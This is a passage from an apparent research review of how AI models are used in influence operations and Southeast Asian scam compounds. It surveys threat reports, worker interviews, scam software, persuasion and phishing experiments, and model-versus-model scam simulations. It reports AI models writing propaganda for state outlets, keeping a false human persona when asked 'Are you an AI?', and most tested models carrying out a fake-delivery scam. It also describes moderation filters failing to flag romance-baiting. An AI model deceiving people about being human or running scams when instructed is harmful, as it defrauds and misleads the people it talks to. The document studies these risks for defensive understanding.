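Access to private models had not removed the need for staff, perhaps partly because some of the tactics in the reports required physical work. Operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, forged documents from an American county court, and filed thousands of complaints against a critic's posts. A language model can draft a forged document, but plain-clothes officers also put up hostile posters near the homes of another critic's relatives, then photographed the posters and circulated the pictures online. A police force may also care less about labour costs than an advertising agency does.

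By the user's own account, the online posting achieved little. The unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. On one YouTube channel attacking Takaichi, no video had more than four views after about a month. The harassment may have been more effective, since intimidating one person doesn't require an audience, and the reports claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. OpenAI did not assign the effort a category on the Breakout Scale.

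### Reach came from existing outlets

Anthropic found that most of the content in its cases drew little or no authentic engagement, and that the widest authentic reach came through state media. In one example, GTG-04001, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write material for the FM station Radio Lengo Songo. According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary company Wagner Group had created and funded the station. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because the station broadcast the material daily and local news outlets carried it.

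The operator chose the topics and talking points. The station had human staff, and Claude also did some of the work of managing them. It wrote contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and after the operator scored employees' articles, it recommended which employees to keep or dismiss.

In a related set of cases, GTG-24015, four users had Claude prepare copy for Russian state outlets such as RT and Sputnik. Anthropic found published matches ranging from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text used in a television broadcast. Claude worked as a sub-editor in newsrooms that were run by people and already had audiences.

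The highest-rated case used AI even less in its public work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes "Dark Clark", a Russian operation behind a supposed research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted, and its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they also used it to create fake leaked documents. But much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local employees, who did not know they were working for Russians.

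An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time, "Bogus Bylines", also used other people's outlets to reach readers. It used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles under fake journalists' names, and real outlets published them, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026). The human editors who accepted the articles distributed them without knowing whom they were helping.

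Some operators don't need AI to fill a website. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake institute whose operators used ChatGPT only for promotional posts and related tasks such as logos and summaries. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere online. The campaign was at the lower end of Category Three.

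The table lists the main cases roughly from least to most automated.

| Operation | What ran without a person | What people kept | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | Nothing reported | Research, planning, running the front | Five |
| GTG-04001 (radio) | Nothing reported | Topics, talking points, broadcasting | Four |
| Data Center Bandwagon, Tech and Tariffs | Nothing confirmed | Topics, audiences, accounts | One |
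| Cyber special operations | Not clear | Planning, harassment, much of the posting | Not rated |
| Fish Food | Not clear | Topics, planning, sales pitches | Three |
| GTG-54002 (news sites) | Writing and publishing articles | Clients, countries, political line | Two |
| GTG-84005 (Malaysia) | Account upkeep, rewriting news, artificial views | Clients, targets, allegations | Two |
| GTG-54006 (Bangladesh) | Writing, scheduled YouTube uploads | Party line, audience, Claude accounts | Three |
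| GTG-84006 (activist) | Profiling, Instagram posting, probably most of the chats | Doctrine, approval | Two |

The categories don't rise with automation, and the two highest belong to operations with little or no automation. This doesn't mean that automation reduces reach, because operators without an audience have more reason to try bulk production or 1,000 fake accounts than operators who control a radio station.

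### Whether bans explain the small audiences

AI companies often see an operation while its operators are still building it, so a small audience, and therefore a low category, may reflect an early ban rather than how well automated content works. Anthropic says it stopped several operations before they could build an audience, including the French news network. Its operators designed the articles to raise the network's sites in search rankings, which can take months.

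The timing weakens this explanation without ruling it out. The French sites were publishing by 11 September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations that it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the sites had at least eleven weeks to find readers. The Chinese police teams are a better test because their posting did not depend on ChatGPT, so a ban by an AI company can't explain why so few people shared their posts. A fake obituary campaign described by the user matches posts from August 2023, which suggests the effort had probably been running for years when OpenAI banned the account. Influence operations also had trouble finding an audience before AI agents were common. OpenAI's first report on them found that the operations had not gained much traction with real people, according to Michigan Public (2024).

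Social media companies also remove accounts, and the Chinese user reported that they had taken down almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi accounts within days. The poor results may be due as much to these removals as to dull content, and an operation that kept its accounts from being removed might do better. The Malaysian platform's warm-up software was an attempt to do this, but Anthropic's evidence does not show how long its accounts stayed up.

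The cases show that producing a lot of content does not by itself bring an audience, but not whether an automated network would find one if nobody interfered for a year. Anthropic can't track the content once an operation goes live, so answering that question would require social media companies' records of how long the accounts lasted and how many real people followed them.

Even complete figures on reach would not show whether anyone changed their mind. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence can be measured only by comparing people's behaviour with what they would probably have done without it, and none of these cases includes such a comparison. Persuasion experiments can make this comparison, but the researchers recruit the audience, while most of these operations failed to attract one.

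## Interviews and investigations inside scam compounds

AI companies can see what scammers type into their models, but not what happens inside the compounds. People who have worked there say the business used AI every day in 2024 and 2025 but still needed hundreds of workers to hold the conversations with targets. Reporting from 2026 shows scam bosses moving and splitting up their teams while continuing to hire.

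### Who the insiders were

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* has the largest set of interviews. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues spoke to 115 low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 people in more senior roles, including team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. They found these interviewees through aid organisations, survivor networks and their own contacts in the region, and interviewed only people who were physically safe and mentally stable enough to take part. They also interviewed five scam victims from a Chinese peer-support group.

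For safety, the interviewers took detailed notes instead of recording. Two researchers then separately labelled the themes in the same subset of interviews. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the labels fit the notes, but it can't show whether an interviewee knew how the whole operation worked.

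### The 87% figure

A compound provides workspace, food and lodging to several scam companies, each with divisions that run particular scams. One insider described a company of about 100 people in teams of 12, where newcomers joined a "customer attracting" team and sent scripted messages. Team leaders answered questions, watched the workers and reported disobedient ones to a "punishment team". Another insider's company had a materials team, so a worker who claimed to be at the beach could immediately send a matching photograph, sometimes one made with AI.

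The 87% figure for hook and line staff comes from the Myanmar division of about 300 people mentioned earlier. The other 13% handled extraction, strategy, money laundering and technical systems. Gressel and colleagues mapped the division using floor plans that trafficking victims sketched and staffing data that human-resources staff confirmed.

The figure counts people by job and doesn't show how much of their work AI had taken over. The paper's abstract goes further, describing 87% of "scam labor" as conversational work that is ready for automation. That description is a judgement about what models could do, and it applies one division's staffing to a whole industry. The researchers identified more than 500 suspected sites in four countries, and divisions running other scams may divide the work differently. Hook and line also include some work besides texting, such as registering accounts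 and appearing on video calls.

### ChatGPT as a writing tool

The researchers added detailed questions about AI in late 2024. All 34 insiders they interviewed after that reported using ChatGPT daily, and 30 mentioned reaching it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Their bosses had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

Workers had a standard copy-and-paste routine in which they asked ChatGPT to polish a draft, translate it, or reply to a victim's pasted messages. One worker who spoke no English preferred ChatGPT to Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones. Gressel and colleagues class these uses as routine, meaning that at least 75% of the 34 described them. Fewer than 35% described "automation pilots", the paper's term for using models to write varied "wrong number" greetings or to help one worker answer several victims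 at once.

One operation was semi-automated, with bots sending the greetings and people taking over as soon as a target replied. Other compounds hadn't automated even the greeting. *Inside the compounds of Asia's $10 billion scam industry* (Wu, 2025) describes trafficked staff who spent 16-hour days texting "hello" over and over, a job that simple bulk-messaging software could do. *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border* (OPB, 2026) reports that there were paper scripts on the desks, including a 24-page character sketch of a woman.

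### Software made for the chat room

Some workers had tools that removed much of the copying and pasting. C4ADS, a Washington-based security nonprofit, and the Associated Press examined two sets of software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used. *Deceptive by Design* (C4ADS, 2026) describes what the software does.

KT Smart Translation lets a worker log in to accounts on 14 platforms and chat in more than 100 languages. The worker can give a role-play chatbot facts about a profession and get suggested replies that suit the role. For instance, someone with no financial training could use it to pose as an analyst. Supervisors can have any chat translated into Chinese.

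The other set, 007TG, had 13 products, many of them for deployment. One checked which phone numbers had WhatsApp or Telegram accounts, another sent messages in bulk while giving each account its own internet address, and a third sold temporary phone numbers for registering new accounts. Much of this is ordinary software that doesn't need a language model. C4ADS looked most closely at SCRM Champion, which manages conversations, and CloudSeven, which monitors staff.

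| Tool | What it does | AI it includes | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| KT Smart Translation | Translates chats and suggests replies in character | GPT-4, ChatGPT, Gemini and other translation services | Choose and send the replies |
| SCRM Champion | Gathers chats from 15 platforms, replies automatically, passes targets between workers | OpenAI models, possibly others | Take over chats and ask for money |
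| CloudSeven | Records hours, takes screenshots and reports on workers' behaviour | More than 20 models and providers, including Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama | Supervise and punish workers |

SCRM Champion comes closest to replacing a worker, because its assistant can answer a target without one. But C4ADS worked from program code, marketing and a 2024 job advert for an engineer to build the product. These sources show what the software was meant to do, but not how often scammers left the automatic replies on. SCRM Champion's code was encrypted, so C4ADS couldn't identify the exact models. C4ADS describes no feature in any of the tools that decides when to ask a victim for money, or how much.

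CloudSeven suggests that the syndicate still relied on human workers, since a syndicate that had replaced them would not need software to record their hours and photograph their screens.

The 007TG business shut down in December 2025, saying hackers had compromised its servers. Payment records connect it to at least four scam networks that together received at least $75 million (AI Incident Database, 2026), but nobody knows how much of that money the software helped bring in.

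Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a compound in Myanmar, where he used AI-based software to pose as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman. His bosses gave him four days to make each victim fall in love. He said he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, and records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in one month. That is nearly 1,700 a day, or about 35 seconds each in a 16-hour day, so most can't have received much more than an opening message. The software let him reach far more people, but the syndicate still needed him and had supervisors with electric batons guard him.

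### Why senior staff ask for the money

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that extraction requires improvising, reading the victim's emotions closely and responding quickly to resistance. The same senior staff also manage the fake trading site, the invented transactions and the laundering. Insiders considered all this work too important to risk automating. The researchers expect people to keep doing it even after AI takes over the earlier stages, which is hard to reconcile with their paper's reference to the "inevitability of full automation".

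There is strong evidence that senior people do this work today. According to the paper, all 145 insiders emphasised the handover to specialists. Its appendix gives a lower count of 127 who reported systematic handovers, which is still a large majority.

There is much less evidence about what bosses would trust AI to do, because only the 34 later interviews covered AI in detail. Most of the other accounts explain why a manager takes over from a junior worker, who may have had only a few weeks' training and may have been forced to work there. A boss might also worry that such a worker would steal the payment or warn the victim. That worry wouldn't apply to a model in the same way, so a syndicate might drop the rule about senior staff once it had tested a model on small payments and found that it worked.

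### Hiring after the raids

Raids should make automation more attractive, since software running on a distant server needs no dormitory or guards. PBS's *Myanmar has declared a zero tolerance policy for cyberscams* reports that Myanmar's military raided the KK Park compound in October 2025 and spent weeks demolishing it. Cambodia began a year-long crackdown in July 2025.

The number of known scam compounds in Cambodia rose despite crackdowns, from 53 to 86 in the year to April 2026, according to Amnesty International figures reported in The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026). Better detection may explain part of the rise. The government had intervened at only 24 of the 86, according to AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026). In Myanmar, the Associated Press reported at least 25 new compounds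 since the raids there.

Many bosses responded by moving their workers or dividing them into smaller groups. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) describes a group that rented a hotel in northern Vietnam from June 2026 and ran romance scams with equipment and data brought from Cambodia. Police charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese person. A Vietnamese anti-scam investigator told Le that a 15-person operation there would cost less than $4,000 to start, because Telegram sellers offer ready-made scripts, databases and money laundering.

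Recruitment for scam jobs continues on Telegram, and Le reports that more of the workers now seem to apply voluntarily. Experienced managers post CVs listing the markets they have targeted and the size of the teams they have supervised. Bosses also seek out workers stranded by the crackdown, because those workers already know the job.

Video calls are a good test of whether AI is replacing people, since face-swapping technology has been available for some time. On *Compound Capitalism*, an episode of the podcast Ear to Asia, the researcher Ling Li said that survivors had described dedicated "AI rooms" for face-swapped calls. She also mentioned software advertised as a solution to human models being hard to recruit and expensive to manage. Yet some bosses evidently still think real models are worth paying for. In late October 2026, a Telegram advert offered $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a model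 to work 12-hour night shifts in Pakistan. A Cambodian security analyst said that such adverts typically recruit people for video calls in romance scams.

### What pushes bosses each way

Better translation makes human workers more useful, though it may also favour automation. C4ADS points out that bosses can now recruit people regardless of the languages they speak. A syndicate that once needed English speakers to target Americans can now give the job to almost anyone who can type, which weakens one of the reasons to replace workers with agents.

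The insiders thought trafficked labour was cheaper than the models, and wages are only part of that comparison. Compounds also take money from their workers through inflated charges (one insider said the bill even covered "breathing seaside air") and ransoms, income that AI models do not provide. One family paid $40,000 to get a relative out of Myanmar. The cost advantage of human labour shrinks if more workers come voluntarily, since they expect wages and some now receive joining bonuses.

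The existing system also makes a lot of money. Marketplace's *Inside a Cambodian cyber scam compound* (2026) gives an estimate of $10 billion a year taken from Americans alone. A boss with a profitable compound has little reason to rebuild it around agents until a competitor shows that doing so earns more.

The 2026 evidence suggests that raids have so far changed where scammers work and the size of their teams more than they have removed the need for workers. Smaller teams may deserve closer attention, because a 15-person group can't assign 260 people to chat and so has more to gain from automatic replies than a large compound does.

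### Who the interviews miss

Interviews with survivors referred by aid organisations are poorly suited to finding an operation that has replaced its workers with AI agents, because such an operation would produce no survivors of forced labour to refer. The Associated Press relied on leaked files and about three dozen current and former scammers, who also came from operations that employed people. Researchers who study job adverts do not depend on aid groups, but they too can find only operations that are hiring.

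Low-level workers also saw only part of the operation. One told Gressel and colleagues that they transferred each account to another team once the relationship was stable and did not know how the money was taken. A worker in that position can't tell whether a person or a model answers the victim next. Managers and AI specialists could see more, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 34 later interviewees were senior. An AI specialist interviewed in November 2024 said language models saved time and made the scripts more convincing, which suggests the models were helping workers more than replacing them.

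OpenAI's 2025 cases show the same copy-and-paste routine as the interviews, which is the main reason to trust the interviews on ordinary practice. OpenAI didn't rely on aid groups to find its cases, so the two sources are unlikely to share the same bias. The podcast adds less independent support, since Li and her fellow guest Ivan Franceschini also co-wrote the interview study.

The interviews also predate the dating-app network of April 2026. The study's main text gives their dates as 2022 to 2025, and its appendix gives 2022 to 2024.

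## Experiments in which AI talks to real people

Scam workers could describe which tasks their bosses had given to AI, but not how well a model would handle a victim alone. Researchers have tested parts of that job on volunteers. Where they compared AI with people, AI usually did at least as well at winning trust, getting clicks and raising small donations. But no trial involved trying to take a participant's savings, so the results are much more informative about how well AI can hold a conversation than about how well it can steal money.

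### Seven days on WhatsApp

Gressel and colleagues designed their trial to imitate the "line" stage of a scam, in which the scammer builds trust with the victim. They recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person and the other an AI agent, but participants didn't know AI was involved. Of the 32 people who started, 10 withdrew for reasons the researchers considered unrelated to the study, leaving 22.

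Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks. The agent's plan began with small talk and moved to more personal subjects, with a "sick day" on day four to draw sympathy. The human partners worked at the university and had six hours of training.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's messages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised each day's chat so the agent could refer back to it. Other software split long replies into short bursts, added typos, delayed answers by minutes and kept the agent offline overnight. If a participant went quiet, a model judged whether a friendly check-in would be welcome. The agent still made mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself twice, but participants accepted excuses like "I am so forgetful today".

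At the end of the week, before learning about the AI, participants rated each partner on statements about trust, such as whether they could confide in the partner. The statements came from established questionnaires on interpersonal trust, online trust and felt connection, and the researchers averaged the ratings into one score. The agent scored higher (p = 0.007; if there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 7 times in 1,000).

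The gap was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and connection (p = 0.020). Scores for reliability (p = 0.076) and online trust (p = 0.085) also favoured the agent, but those differences were not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The evidence that people felt close to the agent is therefore stronger than the evidence that they expected it to keep a promise. Both presumably matter to someone about to send money.

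On day seven, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. The agent persuaded 46% of participants (roughly ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (roughly four).

### How much 22 people can show

The trust result is fairly robust to the small sample because each participant rated both partners. The app result is more fragile because only participants who agreed to one request and refused the other help show which partner was more convincing. If all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the agent's, an exact test on the rounded counts gives p ≈ 0.03. If one of those four refused the agent, p rises to about 0.07.

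The requests also differed: the human partner recommended a puzzle app, while the agent recommended a productivity app that its persona claimed to have worked on. The agent had first mentioned this work two days earlier, and some participants may have installed the app as a favour to a friend. Scammers also prepare their targets this way, but the difference between the requests makes it hard to separate the effect of the partner from the effect of the pretext. Both partners had also introduced themselves as part of the study team, so an app from either probably looked safer than one from a stranger.

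Installing an app is a real step in many investment scams, where the victim has to install a fake trading platform before paying. But a person who agrees to install a free app may still refuse to deposit money. Gressel and colleagues say that their 46% should not be read as a prediction of how many people would lose money. The trial also can't show how many strangers would answer a first message, because the researchers told participants to keep chatting.

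The human partners were beginners compared with scam workers who had months of practice. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the agent, so it may have won trust partly by keeping the conversation going. One participant called the agent's company "almost addictive". An agent that talks this much would give a syndicate an advantage, because a human worker with dozens of targets can't give each of them as much attention.

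After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which one. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the agent had evidently left clues, though Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight. The clues did little to undermine the deception while nobody was looking for them, but they might matter more if people come to expect AI in their private chats.

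### Safety filters and friendly messages

The same researchers tested whether automatic filters would detect a romance-baiting conversation. Their ethics rules barred them from sending real scam chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long dialogues covering the hook and line stages. Human experts checked 40% of these for realism. The researchers then ran every message through three filters that developers can add to their products.

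| Filter | Tax scams flagged | Online shopping scams flagged | Romance-baiting flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | 97.6% | 75.6% | 2.0% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 0% | 0% | 18.8% |
| Google's Perspective API | 0% | 0% | 1.6% |

None of the filters detected romance-baiting. Every flag in the last column was a false alarm, such as when OpenAI's filter classed a message about "rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment. Two of the three tools look mainly for abusive language, so their failure is unsurprising. Llama Guard's failure is more informative because it flagged nearly all the tax scams, which use threats and urgent demands, but found nothing to flag in the friendly chats.

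AI companies may be able to detect these scams despite the test's result, because they can also examine an account's instructions, payments and behaviour over time. Such evidence may have contributed to some of the bans in the threat reports. The test's dialogues also stopped before anyone asked for money. Scammers who used a hosted model to get money from victims would be sending their most incriminating messages to the model's provider, which gives them another reason to use a human worker or an open-weight model at that stage.

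Asking the partner directly was no better protection. The researchers gave the agent's instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked each one five versions of "Are you an AI?" 20 times each. The models kept up the human persona in all 300 answers. They date from 2024 and 2025, but in April 2026 the dating-app studio still got Claude to hide that it was automated.

### Phishing by email and voice

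Phishing trials test a shorter deception, in which a message has to prompt one unwise action. The 2024 trial described earlier, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, had 101 participants in four groups. AI emails produced with some human help drew clicks from 56% of recipients, compared with 54% for fully automated emails. In groups of about 25, that gap is less than one person, so human help made no measurable difference to clicks.

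In a later trial, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to test AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers in California (*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*). The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about emails, and each received one to three. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link, which took them straight to a page explaining the study. About 4.5% of the 268 emails led to a click.

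The click rate may have been much lower because these emails came from templates, whereas the 2024 tool wrote to each recipient individually, or because the volunteers were on guard after receiving several messages within days. The lower rate is therefore not evidence that AI had become worse at phishing or that older people are harder to fool. The trial also included no emails written by people, so it provides no comparison between AI and human scammers.

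Heiding and Lermen describe their work as demonstrating the complete attack pipeline, but it ended at the click. One person who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, told them he had nearly lost money in a real scam but his bank had declined the transaction, so even a victim who tries to pay does not always lose money.

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent phishing study. In it, 4,100 American adults heard or read scam calls made with leading AI voice models, or human versions of those calls. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply. The figure reached 36% for calls in which a relative seemed to be in distress.

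The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive participants found the caller. Some AI voices, notably one from the company Sesame, scored about as well as human voices. Synthetic voices no longer seem to be much of an obstacle to automating short calls. But participants judged recordings and transcripts, so none of them had a scammer waiting for an answer, and no model had to handle an unexpected question. The percentages also include people who were unsure, some of whom would surely have hung up.

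### Raising real money

The best evidence on payments comes from charity fundraising. In the last of four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants each received a £1 bonus, had a short text conversation, and could then donate any part of the bonus to Save the Children. Some participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 and others with one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for years. A control group chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic.

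Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence per person over the control group, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence. It persuaded somewhat more people to give, but had a larger effect on how much donors gave. With 2,888 participants, this result is far more reliable than the WhatsApp trial's.

A donation of this kind is still very different from extraction. The money was a small bonus that participants had just received, the charity was real, and they didn't have to believe a false story to give. They also didn't have to be persuaded to make a second payment after the first had gone wrong, as romance-baiting victims often are.

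The other experiments suggest that the AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its replies. On British policy questions, AI moved people's views 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

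An AI agent posing as a lover has to text like a person, so it can't make full use of its ability to supply facts in long messages. The agent in the WhatsApp trial wrote messages of only 10 to 30 words, with delays, and still won more trust than its human counterparts, probably more through attention and warmth than through facts. The fundraising result may therefore apply more to a fake financial adviser, who can plausibly send long explanations, than to a romantic persona.

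Hackenburg and colleagues also found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that participants were poor at telling which partners had made things up. A fraudster who invents investment returns could benefit from both. However, when the researchers gave the donation group another £1 about four and a half months later, they could not detect any remaining effect on giving. A fading effect matters less to a scammer who messages the victim every day than to an influence operation that gets one chance to change a voter's mind.

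One experiment comes closer to the decision a romance-baiting victim faces. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people choosing correctly fell by almost 30 percentage points. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less effectively.

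The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest in the choice. This suggests that warning people about an adviser's motives may not protect them much. But it is easier to persuade people to choose badly between two funds in an experiment than to send their savings to an unfamiliar website, particularly when relatives or a bank may object.

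### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Most of these trials ensured that participants paid attention to the AI. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion without ensuring this. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject arose naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

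Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. In standard deviations, which measure how widely people's views vary, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36, about a tenfold difference. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot can't force users into a debate.

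This is a serious problem for anyone planning to shift opinion through an assistant that people use for other things, but it applies less directly to scams. Although a romance-baiting persona hides its motive, it has the victim's full attention for weeks and eventually argues openly for investing. In that respect, the scam resembles the open conversation more than the covert one. Getting a stranger to start and continue such a conversation is the difficult part.

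In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly that the persuasive power measured in studies has not carried over to the real world. The influence operations in the threat reports fit that argument, since most of them failed to find an audience. The argument is weaker for fraud, because successful scammers have good reason to hide their success.

### The stage that researchers can't test

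The trials are unevenly spread across the six-stage pipeline. In this table, the second column gives the stage that each trial most resembles.

| Trial | Closest stage | What participants did | What they could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 spear-phishing trial | Targeting, content | Clicked a link | Nothing |
| Heiding and Lermen | Content | Clicked a link | Nothing |
| Heiding and colleagues | Conversation, without replies | Said whether they would comply | Nothing |
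| Gressel and colleagues | Conversation | Chatted for a week, installed an app | Nothing |
| Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla | Conversation | Used a chatbot for eight weeks | Nothing |
| Greubel and colleagues | Conversation, part of extraction | Chose between virtual funds | No savings of their own |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation, a small payment | Donated part of a bonus | Up to £1 |

The experiments did not test deployment, because the researchers recruited the participants themselves. Their agents did not have to register accounts, survive a platform's bans or get a stranger to reply. The experiments did not test cash-out either, because there were no stolen payments to launder.

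The experiments leave out extraction mainly for ethical reasons. University ethics boards would not allow researchers to take someone's savings by deception, because of the risk to participants. The board that approved the WhatsApp trial accepted the deception about AI because the risks were no greater than those of everyday messaging. Even then, software scanned the chats for signs of distress and a staff member reviewed them twice a day. The researchers limited the trial to a week partly to avoid emotional attachment, which the real scam depends on.

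Other researchers stopped even earlier. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants heard only the opening of each scam call, before any request for money or personal details. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), researchers asked people how suspicious AI-written emails looked, because testing the emails on their intended targets raised substantial ethical concerns. Field experiments without consent are not an easy alternative. University of Zurich researchers posted AI-generated comments on a Reddit debating forum without authorisation, in an experiment that ended early. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the tactics those covert AI agents used.

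Researchers could get somewhat closer to real fraud by giving participants a larger sum, letting an agent try to persuade them to hand it over across several rounds, and returning the money afterwards. That would test whether a model can handle participants' doubts and ask for a second payment. It still wouldn't reproduce the fear of someone who has already sent most of what they own to a fake trading site.

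A scam syndicate doesn't need ethics approval, so it could test an agent on a few hundred low-value victims, compare the takings with those of its own staff, and keep the results secret. Researchers who want to study the stage at which a scammer asks for money, without harming anyone, have instead had AI models play the victims.

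## Simulated scams between AI models

Having AI models play both sides of a scam lets researchers repeat it hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, without real victims. In these simulations, most of the current models tested will conduct a simple scam conversation when instructed to. The simulations are much weaker evidence of how many people would pay, because models playing customers tend to be more cooperative than real customers.

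### What a model can do and what it will do

A model that can run a scam may still refuse, so researchers need to test capability and willingness separately. The older tests measured capability. Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, gave GPT-4o a voice and a web browser and had it attempt five phone scams, five times each. The researchers played a victim who gave up passwords and security codes on request. The agent succeeded in 9 of the 25 attempts (36%), at an average cost of under $0.75 per success. Its one successful bank transfer moved real money and took 26 browser actions and about three minutes.

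Many of the failures came from misheard usernames or passwords. Fang and colleagues left persuasion out of the test, so the 36% success rate measures how well a 2024 model could operate websites during a phone call. Current models are probably much better at that.

In MakeMePay, a persuasion test built by OpenAI, one model plays a con artist and tries to talk another into handing over some of the $100 it has supposedly just received. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, published in February 2025, reports results from 1,000 conversations per con artist, with GPT-4o always playing the victim. GPT-4.5 got paid most often, in 57% of its conversations, but the deep research model took the most money, 21% of the total available.

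The two rankings differ because GPT-4.5 often asked for only $2 or $3. If it had received $3 every time it was paid, it would have collected less than 2% of the money. A scammer would care more about the total than the number of payments. Newer scores may not exist. OpenAI decided in April 2025 to stop specifically evaluating its models' persuasive abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

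### Free furniture, paid delivery

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, a study for the security company F-Secure, Squire (2026) tested models' willingness to carry out a scam common on sites such as Facebook Marketplace. The scammer offers an item for free, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire had ten off-the-shelf models each play a seller of patio furniture who asked for $70 for delivery, or $35 now and $35 on arrival if the buyer hesitated. The same model also played the buyer, but in that role it saw only the seller's visible messages.

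Squire wrote four buyer personas. Each model held 30 conversations with each persona, for a total of 1,200 conversations of up to 12 turns. A payment counted only if the seller had named an account to send it to.

The buyer paid in advance in 737 conversations, or 61%. In 196 others, the seller refused the task or stopped selling to warn the buyer. Excluding those 196, Squire counts 1,004 conversations that the model "played", and the buyer paid in 73% of them, typically by the third turn. A human coder agreed with the automated outcome labels in 92 of 100 sampled conversations, so the totals are a fairly reliable record of what the models did.

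| Model | Refused, or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer left, or no result | Paid, as share of those played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 13 | 99 | 4 | 4 | 93% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 104 | 2 | 13 | 87% |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 0 | 102 | 10 | 8 | 85% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super (Nvidia) | 0 | 92 | 1 | 27 | 77% |
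| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro (OpenAI) | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 0 | 89 | 12 | 19 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 78 | 41 | 1 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 7 | 25 | 88 | 0 | 22% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None played |

Grok refused every time, usually in its first message. Muse refused or warned in nearly half of its conversations but was paid in most of the rest. The other eight models took part almost every time. Squire ran 40 more conversations with GPT set to reason for longer. The three easier buyers still paid every time, and the hardest never did.

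### How the instructions shaped the result

The personas differed in what the buyer needed before paying.

| Buyer | What the buyer needed | Paid, of conversations played |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | An account to send the money to | 227 of 255 (89%) |
| Progressive | Also delivery within a day or two, and terms that stayed the same | 227 of 260 (87%) |
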